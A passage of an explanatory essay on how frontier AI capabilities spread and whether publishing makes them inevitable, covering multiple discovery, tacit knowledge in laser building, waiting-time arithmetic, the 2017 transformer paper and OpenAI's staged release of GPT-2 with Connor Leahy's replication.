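# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread, and whether publishing them makes them inevitable

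## What reproduction, lag and inevitability mean

Frontier AI laboratories, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI systems of their day. When one of them shows that a system can do something new, other developers usually build systems that can do it too. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability, or of the means to build it, from its first developer to others. Its speed affects competition between companies and between countries, how long only a few groups have a hazardous capability, and any policy meant to gain time.

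A laboratory that has trained a model to do something no other model can, and knows which change in the method was responsible, can publish everything, publish a paper without the code, sell access to the model while keeping the method private, or say nothing. A common argument for publishing is that silence would achieve little, because a rival will have the same result within months anyway. Whether that is right in a given case depends on what would spread, how it would spread, and how long rivals would have needed without help.

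### What spreads, and by which routes

An idea can fit in a sentence, for instance that a certain kind of network keeps improving as it grows. Even the news that something worked helps a rival, who then knows that the effort is not hopeless. A working method also includes the code, the data, the settings, and a practical sense of which of these matter. A trained model is the file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that the method produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without knowing how to make another.

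In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that a publication most affects people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it alone. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A strong scientific insight most helps very capable teams that had nearly reached it. Code is more helpful to weaker teams, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights most help those who cannot pay for the training run.

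Publication is the most visible route. Bostrom (2017) reported in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with source code. He also considered the movement of staff and interns between organisations an important channel, and new hires can bring knowledge that no paper contains. A second group may reach the same result independently, working from the same earlier literature. Someone may leak or steal the code or the weights. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and customer access to the stronger model can be enough to do this.

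Finally, the developer may give the weights away. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, even if its data and training code stay secret. A closed model can be used only through a service run by its developer or the developer's partners. Closing a model rules out lawful downloading but leaves the other routes open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a welfare model of release decisions, adds another route, which is buying access through intermediaries.

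Reproduction means rebuilding a described method independently and obtaining its reported result. Matching means reaching the same level of capability by any method. A team that gets a paper's score with a different design has matched the result but not reproduced it. A reproduction is evidence that the description was good enough to work from, perhaps with some outside help, whereas a match can happen even when the description was useless or never existed.

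Lag is the time between the first developer's announcement of a result and another group's reproducing or matching it. It leaves out the time the developer had the result before announcing it, which may be long. Lag differs from counterfactual delay, which is how much later a capability would have appeared if one developer had not built, published or released it. If a rival matches a result four months after a detailed paper is published, the lag is four months. The counterfactual delay could be a week if the rival was nearly finished, or three years if the paper supplied a step the rival was missing.

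### Three claims behind the word "inevitable"

Someone who calls a capability inevitable may mean that somebody would eventually develop it. This claim is fairly easy to support with evidence that the necessary tools exist, that the problem attracts attention, and that the method doesn't depend on a resource only one group has.

A stronger version is that somebody would develop the capability within a set time, such as a year. This claim needs evidence about how many groups are working on the problem and how close they are to solving it.

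The strongest version of the inevitability claim is that this developer's choice makes no difference. Supporting it requires comparing what happens with what would have happened if the developer had acted otherwise, and the date of arrival is only part of that comparison. If a rival would have reached the capability in six months and kept it closed, publishing the method now brings the capability forward by six months and also puts the method in many more hands. In that case, the timed claim that the capability would arrive within a year is true, but the no-difference claim is false. People arguing loosely about AI often use evidence for the eventual claim, that the capability will arrive at some point, to support the no-difference claim.

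### The argument from multiple discovery

The classic evidence for inevitability is multiple discovery, in which two or more groups independently make the same finding at about the same time. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that inventions become inevitable once their preconditions are in place, regardless of any single inventor. They drew the cases, which date from 1420 to 1901, from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to Kelly (2010). They counted five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

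In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the prerequisite knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned to the problem. Two years earlier, in a remark quoted by a contributor to the website Edge, he had gone further and suggested that all scientific discoveries are "in principle" multiples. Merton's conditions fit frontier AI rather well, since the leading groups read the same literature, buy similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks.

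Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples, so their list of 148 cases doesn't show how many discoveries were singletons, made only once. The 148 cases could be most inventions or a small fraction of them. According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that the theory does not account for singletons and that, on close inspection, some cases fit the pattern of multiples much better than others.

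A defender of Merton can reply that many singletons would have been multiples if other groups hadn't stopped looking once the result was published. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because publication stops the work that would show whether a second discovery was coming.

The lists are also weak evidence about timing. In most of the 148 cases, the separate discoveries fell within the same decade, according to *A collection of existing parts*, a popular retelling from Writing for Your Life. A gap of several years counts as simultaneous in a history of five centuries, but a laboratory deciding whether to hold back a model is usually thinking in months. For that decision, the lists support the claim that others will eventually develop the same capability but give almost no evidence of how soon.

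### What laser builders could not learn from papers

The multiples literature concerns first discovery, while the British sociologist Harry Collins studied attempts to reproduce a result after it had been announced. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed physicists who wanted to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins gave the pseudonym "Origin", had announced the laser early in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler type could make another in a few days.

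Origin's first journal article appeared in June 1970, and many other publications followed. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed staff at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved people moving for a long period. Go-betweens did not help, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

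The articles left some information out to keep it secret. A member of Origin said that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing, but never enough to let others do it. But much of what the articles lacked was tacit knowledge, the know-how that a method needs but its written description leaves out. Often the builders could not have written it down. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part everyone at the time thought insignificant. One laboratory had equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the tolerances were tight, and it found the machining impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked well.

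Collins warned that his laser case was untypical, because the field was new and the work experimental, and he allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without any literature at all. Later articles were also better, and one gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. Collins (2001) cites studies that found the same effect in nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery. An important difference for AI is that laboratories can copy software exactly. Copied code includes many of the small choices that a paper omits, and anyone who receives a model's weights can run it without its makers' skill in training.

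The laser study offers evidence both for and against inevitability. Origin had its first working device early in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Many laboratories worldwide were then trying to raise the pressure of gas lasers, and by Collins's account none had got beyond about half an atmosphere when Origin announced its device. Yet he adds in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the second, more complicated type of TEA laser. The simpler type seems not to have occurred to them. Counting the groups in the field would not have revealed that others were close to the harder design but apparently not to the easier one.

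### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula makes the timed claim and the no-difference claim more precise. Suppose that several groups work on a problem independently, and that group 1 succeeds at a rate of λ1 per year, group 2 at λ2, and so on. A rate of 0.5 a year means that in any short interval the chance of success is 0.5 times the length of the interval in years, however long the group has been trying. The chance that group 1 is still without success after t years is then e^(−λ1·t). For independent groups one multiplies these chances, so the rates add up in the exponent, and the expected wait until somebody succeeds is

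1 / (λ1 + λ2 + ...) years.

Commey uses the same rule for a single actor who has several routes to a capability.

If three groups each have a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected wait until the first one succeeds is 1/1.5 years, or 8 months. With two groups it is 1/1.0 years, or 12 months. Removing one group before the work starts therefore adds 4 months to the wait on average.

If a laboratory already has the result and stays silent, the expected wait until one of its two rivals gets there is the full 12 months from today, because under this formula the rivals' past work does not shorten their remaining time. This is consistent with the 4-month figure, since each of the three groups has a one-in-three chance of being first, and a third of 12 months is 4. The table gives the same quantities for other numbers of groups, all with a rate of 0.5.

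| Groups at the start | Expected wait for the first success | Extra wait if one group never takes part | Wait for the next group if the first stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 0.3 months | 2.7 months |

In a crowded field any one group is close to redundant, which is the strongest argument for the no-difference claim. But the formula assumes that groups are independent, and groups that read the same papers are not. Commey states this assumption openly, saying that the model excludes common shocks, which are events that speed up or slow down every group together.

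Suppose instead that the groups in the example share a literature that is equally likely to contain the key ingredient or lack it. Every group's rate is 0.9 a year if the ingredient is there and 0.1 if it is not, so the average rate is still 0.5. The average wait with three groups is now 4.4 months in the good case and 40 in the bad one, or about 22 overall, compared with 8 in the original example. Removing one group adds 2 months in the good case and 20 in the bad. Observers who know only that three capable teams are at work cannot tell which case applies, so they cannot tell whether the laboratory in question is dispensable.

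A second problem is that a laboratory's papers can raise its rivals' rates. If two rivals each work at 0.5 a year only because they can read the leader's papers, and would manage 0.25 without them, then the wait would be 24 months if the leader published nothing, instead of the 12 the formula gave. Groups that succeed at nearly the same time may therefore have relied on the same source. Some steps, such as a three-month training run, also take a fixed time however many groups are working, so even a very crowded field has a minimum wait.

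Bostrom gives a related calculation in a note, calling it too simple to be realistic. It assumes that a system needs k key ideas, and that each arrives independently at a rate r per researcher-year. In y years, a lone researcher has a chance p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding any given idea, and a chance p^k of finding them all. For a team of n researchers who share their findings, the chance of finding any given idea is q = 1 − e^(−rny). The team's advantage over the lone researcher is (q/p)^k, which grows quickly with k. If ry = 0.1, n = 10 and three ideas are missing, the team's chance is 25 per cent and the lone researcher's is less than 0.1 per cent, a ratio of about 290. If others have published two of the three ideas, the ratio falls to 6.6. Open publication thus affects who can reach a result as well as when somebody does, because it lets small groups obtain results that otherwise only large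 ones could.

### Would others have had it anyway?

The central factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of misuse is counterfactual possession, meaning that a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or read it in someone else's paper. A state may employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but many other wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power, so Shevlane and Dafoe thought it a mistake to judge by the most capable attacker. The content of the disclosure also matters, since many people can rebuild a model from a paper but few of them could have come up with the ideas in it. The same test applies to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe noted that large technology companies may be the most likely of all to find the insight on their own.

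Their most contested proposal is that researchers should disregard whether others will publish, and ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". With lags like those in the table above, ten laboratories might each reason that staying silent alone would delay the spread by less than three months. All ten would then publish, though joint silence might have delayed it by years. The proposal seems right as a rule for setting norms, but it does not help much as a forecast, because a laboratory that cannot bind its competitors can still achieve only the short delay, and it may have to decide alone.

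In Bostrom's version of the question, the answer depends on how far off very advanced AI is. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. His main worry was that openness would tighten the race towards such AI, leaving the leading developer with too small a lead to pause for safety work. But if such systems are reasonably far off, he thought, information released today might well have "diffused widely anyway" by the final stage of the race, so early openness would do little to tighten it. This defence of openness weakens as the final stage gets closer, because the information has less time to spread by other means.

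## The 2017 transformer paper

Eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, in June 2017. They built it for machine translation, but other groups soon used it for almost every task involving text. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial on translation methods, describes it as the dominant approach in language processing. Google released the method, the settings and the code together, so the case shows how fast a capability spreads when its first developer withholds almost nothing. It has also become a standard example in arguments about whether a single idea can change the pace of AI.

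### How self-attention works

Before 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent neural networks, the most successful type being the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a hidden state, a list of numbers that has to carry forward everything relevant from the earlier words. Many of these systems also had an attention mechanism, which gave the network direct access to particular words in the sentence it was translating. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent part and kept the attention.

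A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three matrices that it has learned in training, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A large dot product marks the other word as relevant. For all words at once, the calculation is

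Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is how many numbers a key contains. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

This example uses the three words "river bank flooded" and made-up numbers. Each key has four entries, so √d_k is 2, and the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

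| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| flooded | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Two thirds of the weight is on "river", so the vector the next layer receives already reflects which kind of bank the sentence is about.

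The division by √d_k keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The keys in the paper have 64 entries, so a typical score would be about 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the training signal almost vanishes then. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

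Each layer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relationships between words. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position.

### Why it trains in parallel

A recurrent network must compute the hidden state for each word before it can compute the state for the next. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the same step-by-step dependence holds when the training procedure works backwards through the network to correct it, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Within each layer, a transformer can process all the words at the same time, so a graphics processor (GPU), which is built to do thousands of multiplications at once, can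 handle a whole sentence in one pass.

The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every pair of words. For n words and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d². With 50 words and the paper's usual vector length of 512, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two counts are equal at 512 words, and beyond that self-attention needs more operations, although it can still do them in parallel. The benefit of parallelism applies only to training, because a transformer still writes a translation one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later work.

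### Scores, hardware and code

The paper reports results on two public translation tests using BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations out of 100. The strongest earlier systems were Google's recurrent network with specialised sub-networks (a mixture of experts) and Facebook's convolutional translator. Some of the best results came from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models.

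| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training operations (German; French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook convolutional, single | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸; 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Google mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹; 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook convolutional, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹; 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

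Even the small transformer beat every earlier ensemble on German, but the French result was less clear. The small model scored below every earlier system with a listed French score. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract but 41.0 in the main text, and the lower score would put it behind the best ensemble.

The saving in compute depends heavily on which models are compared. On German, the small transformer used about a third of the operations of Facebook's single model and about 1/55 of those of the most expensive recurrent ensemble. The big transformer used more than twice as many operations as Facebook's single model and scored three BLEU points higher.

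The small model trained in 12 hours and the big one in three and a half days, each on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Many university groups could afford this. Finding the design had taken much more computing and labour, judging by the note on contributions, which mentions "countless model variants" and long work on the software. But someone copying the result didn't have to repeat that search. The paper gives the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the other training settings, both datasets were public, and the code was on GitHub in a library called tensor2tensor. With the code, readers had far less tacit knowledge to acquire than the laser builders Collins studied.

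### What was already public

Most of the transformer's ingredients had already been published. In September 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could draw on any word of the source sentence while writing the translation. The network still processed words in order. In January 2016 Cheng, Dong and Lapata used self-attention, which is attention within a single text, but they kept a recurrent network, the LSTM. Later that year Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit published a model that used attention without any recurrence. It judged how two sentences were related and did not generate text. Uszkoreit later joined the transformer team, where he proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention.

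Other groups were trying to remove the same bottleneck with convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours and can process all positions at once. DeepMind's ByteNet appeared in October 2016 and Facebook's convolutional translator in May 2017, a month before the transformer. These networks need several layers to connect distant words, so the number of operations needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them, linearly in Facebook's model and logarithmically in ByteNet. In a transformer, that number is constant. Facebook's model also had attention from the translation back to the source sentence, but it used convolutions where the transformer uses self-attention.

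Vaswani and colleagues described the transformer as the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for the fast weight programmer of 1991, in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that attention without the softmax step is mathematically equivalent to a fast weight programmer. The 1991 design lacked softmax and had no competitive result on a large language task, and the transformer paper does not cite it. Whoever deserves the credit, the 1991 design is poor evidence that the transformer was about to appear, because if the principle was already in print, it took 26 years for anyone to build a leading translation system on it.

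### Reimplementations, GPT and BERT

Outsiders reproduced the result within a year. In April 2018 Alexander Rush of Harvard published a line-by-line reimplementation with commentary. In June 2018 a Facebook team reported matching the paper's English–German score with much faster training, which took under five hours on eight newer GPUs.

By then the design had also spread beyond translation. The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In June 2018 OpenAI's GPT used only the decoder, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then adapted to particular tasks. In October 2018 Google's BERT used the encoder, which Google trained to fill in blanked-out words. The same year Baevski and Auli published a decoder-only transformer for language modelling, which is included in the data for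 *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Auli had helped design Facebook's convolutional translator, so a member of the closest rival team had moved to the transformer within about 18 months.

OpenAI, not Google, then took the decoder-only design to much larger sizes, although Google had invented it and had more computing power. Google was building big transformers too, and the larger version of BERT had about three times as many parameters as GPT. But the two companies had different purposes. Vaswani and colleagues listed images, audio and video, attention restricted to nearby words, and faster generation as future work, but not a much larger general model of text. OpenAI had centred its language research on next-word prediction, and the transformer removed the main obstacle to using more compute for it.

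OpenAI was also well placed to understand the paper. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, and Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, had worked together on three of the papers it cites. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, OpenAI was in the Goldilocks zone, able to use the idea at once but apparently not about to discover it. Google's openness in 2017 gave OpenAI the basis for its main product, and Google later tightened its rules on what its researchers could publish.

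### Two views of how much one idea matters

In September 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued at length about whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps. They were looking for bets on which their forecasts of how powerful AI will arrive would differ, and they used the transformer as one of their test cases.

Christiano thinks large jumps become rare as a field grows, because many people are trying to improve the same measures and quickly find the easy gains. He described the transformer as an LSTM with attention, with the LSTM removed. In his account, deep learning works because different groups found modest improvements that accumulated: residual connections that let signals skip layers, better activation functions, normalisation, better starting values and attention. He considers the transformer one more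 of these, and a smaller jump than some before it. On this view, the field would have arrived at something similar fairly soon without it, and performance over time would have looked much the same.

Yudkowsky thinks that many more ideas as big as the transformer remain to be found, and that people are not searching for them very systematically. He argued that trends in a single technology often break down, and that trends spanning several technologies occasionally break upward when a new algorithm as important as the transformer comes out. He suspected that the best earlier designs, scaled up to the size of the first GPT, would have failed or levelled off. But he did not claim that the transformer was a great insight. When Christiano asked, he said it was hard to tell how important it would prove historically, and he ranked highest the earlier discovery of how to train deep networks without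 their internal signals exploding or dying out.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a test when Christiano said he would be surprised by any clever new idea that helped more than using four times as much compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have met that standard in 2017. Christiano read the translation results as a gain of 10 to 100 times, agreed that it would have, and counted this as evidence against his own view. He expected later gains to be smaller because the field had grown. Yudkowsky advised checking such a surprising claim. The paper's table cannot settle the matter, because the comparisons above range from a threefold saving to a 55-fold one on a single language pair.

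Christiano also said it would count more heavily against him than a one-off saving if an idea made the difference between a method that wasn't scaling and one that was. Some of those who side with Yudkowsky say the transformer was such an idea. They argue that LSTMs levelled off at around 100 million parameters and nobody has produced a recurrent equivalent of GPT-3, so we can easily see what would have happened without transformers. But researchers largely stopped improving LSTMs once something better was available, so the lack of progress after 2017 doesn't show what a few thousand people would have achieved if they had had nothing else to work on.

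Christiano's case has a weakness too, because a design can be a small step from existing ones and still take years to find. Attention had been public for almost three years before anyone removed the recurrent network from a translator and relied on self-attention. Some of the evidence also suggests that luck helped the team get there. According to *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, a journalist's account of the project, Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing two colleagues discuss self-attention in a hallway. He then proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the way of marking position, according to the paper's note on contributions. Llion Jones, another of the inventors, recalled in a conversation that NVIDIA hosted and reported that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that "to our surprise it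 started getting better". Removing parts is routine, so another laboratory could have made the same discovery, but it would first have needed a model with enough self-attention to survive the removal.

### A reconstruction with hindsight

*You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial by the essayist Gwern Branwen, derives the transformer in steps, each solving a problem left by the one before. It begins with tables of how often short word sequences occur. These fail on rare sequences, so the next step represents words as vectors, so that what is learned about one word also applies to similar words. A small network can learn the vectors, but it takes in only a fixed window of text. Convolutions apply the same weights all along the text, and spacing them out widens the window, but information from a distant word must still pass intact through many layers. Mixing every position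 with every other solves this, but the mixing weights are fixed. Self-attention instead computes the weights from the words themselves, with a separate set for each word that covers the whole sequence. Position markers and multiple heads complete the design.

The reconstruction shows that no step requires knowledge or equipment that only one group had. This supports the claim that somebody would eventually have built something similar, but it gives little indication of when. Gwern concedes that the actual discovery involved a huge amount of trial and error, and that the move to queries, keys and values, which he calls the trickiest step, is not obvious. Two of the intermediate steps, a network called MLP-Mixer and convolutions whose weights depend on the input, became well known only after 2017, through researchers who could already compare them with the transformer. Someone who already knows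 the final design also never has to consider the hundreds of other modifications that looked just as promising at the time.

### How much the architecture was worth

Compute-equivalent gain is a better measure of the transformer's advantage. It is the factor by which the older design's training compute would have to grow to match the transformer's performance. Ho and colleagues estimated it from published results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data, its publication date and whether it is a transformer. Their median estimate of the gain was 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

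Ho and colleagues also found that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given performance about every 8.4 months. A factor of 7.2 is 2.85 halvings, or about two years of such progress. Training budgets were also doubling roughly every six months. If both trends had continued without the transformer, effective compute would have doubled every three and a half months, and leading models would have been about 10 months behind (6 to 19 months across the interval). This fits Christiano's picture fairly well, but the method treats the transformer's advantage as nearly the same at every scale, and Ho and colleagues warn that it may understate the benefit if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

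Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this directly by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same text. They measured reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that a better model could remove. With C as the number of training operations, their fits were

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

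Both designs improve with compute, but the transformer improves faster. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. In the fitted curves, the advantage was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. They also trained a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 and found almost the same exponent (−0.089), so those improvements do not explain the difference in slope.

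The larger numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolations. The biggest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters, and 2023 compute budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than what any of them used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times from all the innovations they consider. That estimate falls to 485 times if the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller, and rises to 35,860 times if it is 25 per cent larger. They also compared the transformer with a plain single-layer LSTM, and note that more careful tuning might narrow the gap. However, they used passages of only 128 tokens (words or word pieces), which may hide part of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

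Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 77 as only slightly above earlier ones, and credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60. But Ho and colleagues were quoting an older comparison by Hernandez and Brown between a transformer and a 2014 network on French translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, so the two studies disagree more than the later one suggests. Part of the difference probably comes from method, since the survey of published models by Ho and colleagues averages over many scales and many improved recurrent designs, while the controlled experiment by Gundlach and colleagues compares one fixed LSTM with one fixed transformer.

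The measured slopes fall between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions. LSTMs kept improving with scale in these experiments, whereas Yudkowsky expected the older designs to stop improving at larger sizes. But the transformer's advantage over them grew with scale instead of staying fixed.

### A world that kept recurrent networks

If the transformer had not been published or discovered in 2017, a world still using recurrent networks would have fallen further behind ours each year that budgets rose, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A fixed advantage would have meant a constant lag. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a factor of 77 corresponds to 3.1 years of growth and a factor of 352 to 4.2 years. An LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would thus have performed about as well as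 a transformer trained on a budget from early 2019.

Even this assumes that developers would have kept raising their budgets. They did so partly because the gains from larger transformers kept justifying the expense, and slower returns from LSTMs would have made investors more hesitant. According to NVIDIA's report of the same conversation, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and said that an industrial revolution on steam was possible but "it would just have been a pain".

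The calculation also assumes that recurrent networks would have stayed as they were, which is unlikely. Researchers have since designed recurrent networks that train in parallel, including Mamba in 2023 and xLSTM in 2024, and by 2025 Nvidia and Alibaba had released models that mix recurrent and attention layers. So there was more than one way to remove the bottleneck that the transformer removed. But these designs came years later, from people who had studied transformers and were trying to match them with fewer computing resources, and the mixed models still keep some attention layers. They are not evidence that anyone would have found an alternative by 2019.

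Scale also affects who could have made the discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this kind of improvement may look modest or even harmful in small experiments, so researchers with little compute have no reason to pursue it. Fewer groups could therefore have recognised the transformer's value than could have invented it. But those groups had more compute every year, which would have made the advantage easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the importance of such improvements is moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without also limiting compute will not work. This is partly because developers who already have the algorithm gain efficiency just by training larger models.

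If the Google team had never formed, Facebook or DeepMind would most likely have reached a similar design gradually, by adding more attention to a convolutional translator, finding that it helped, and eventually asking whether the convolutions were necessary. Since at least three capable groups were working on the same bottleneck, a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, but nothing in the record rules out six months or five years. If Google had instead built the transformer and kept it private, competitors would have seen its translations improve and known that a better method existed. Its researchers would also still have changed jobs, and all eight members of the team have since left the company. The secret would probably have lasted less time than it would have taken others to discover the transformer from scratch, though even a year's delay would have moved GPT from June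 2018 to the middle of 2019.

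## GPT-2, 2019: a model withheld and rebuilt

OpenAI followed its first GPT model with GPT-2, which had the same basic design but more than ten times the parameters and training data. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper on how the model worked, but withheld the full model for nine months. Two master's students released their own version after about six months. Because OpenAI had published the method but not the weights, the case shows fairly directly what withholding weights can achieve.

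### What OpenAI published and what it kept

The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI collected links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. The model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, and it set records on several language tests without any training for them. But it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable.

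OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abusive posts and spam. It therefore withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code, and released the paper, a much smaller model and text-generation code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers would be able to rebuild and release the model, but wanted to limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI also wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

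A post on the fast.ai website the next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), pointed out that OpenAI's concern was about scale. The design was already public, so a rival mainly needed large amounts of text and computing power, and the right training settings.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse.

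| Date in 2019 | Largest model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and text-generating code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May it also shared the two largest models with selected partners. The date of the last step comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The headline makes the danger sound much more certain than OpenAI did in February.

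### Connor Leahy's weaker copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. Google lent him the expensive part, a large cluster of its AI chips (TPUs), through a free programme for researchers. He had never used TPUs or a transformer before. On 6 June (the date given in a list of his posts), he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

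The copy turned out to be poor. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it picked at random from 20 words. With OpenAI's help, Leahy compared the two models and published the results in his *Addendum* (2019).

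| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

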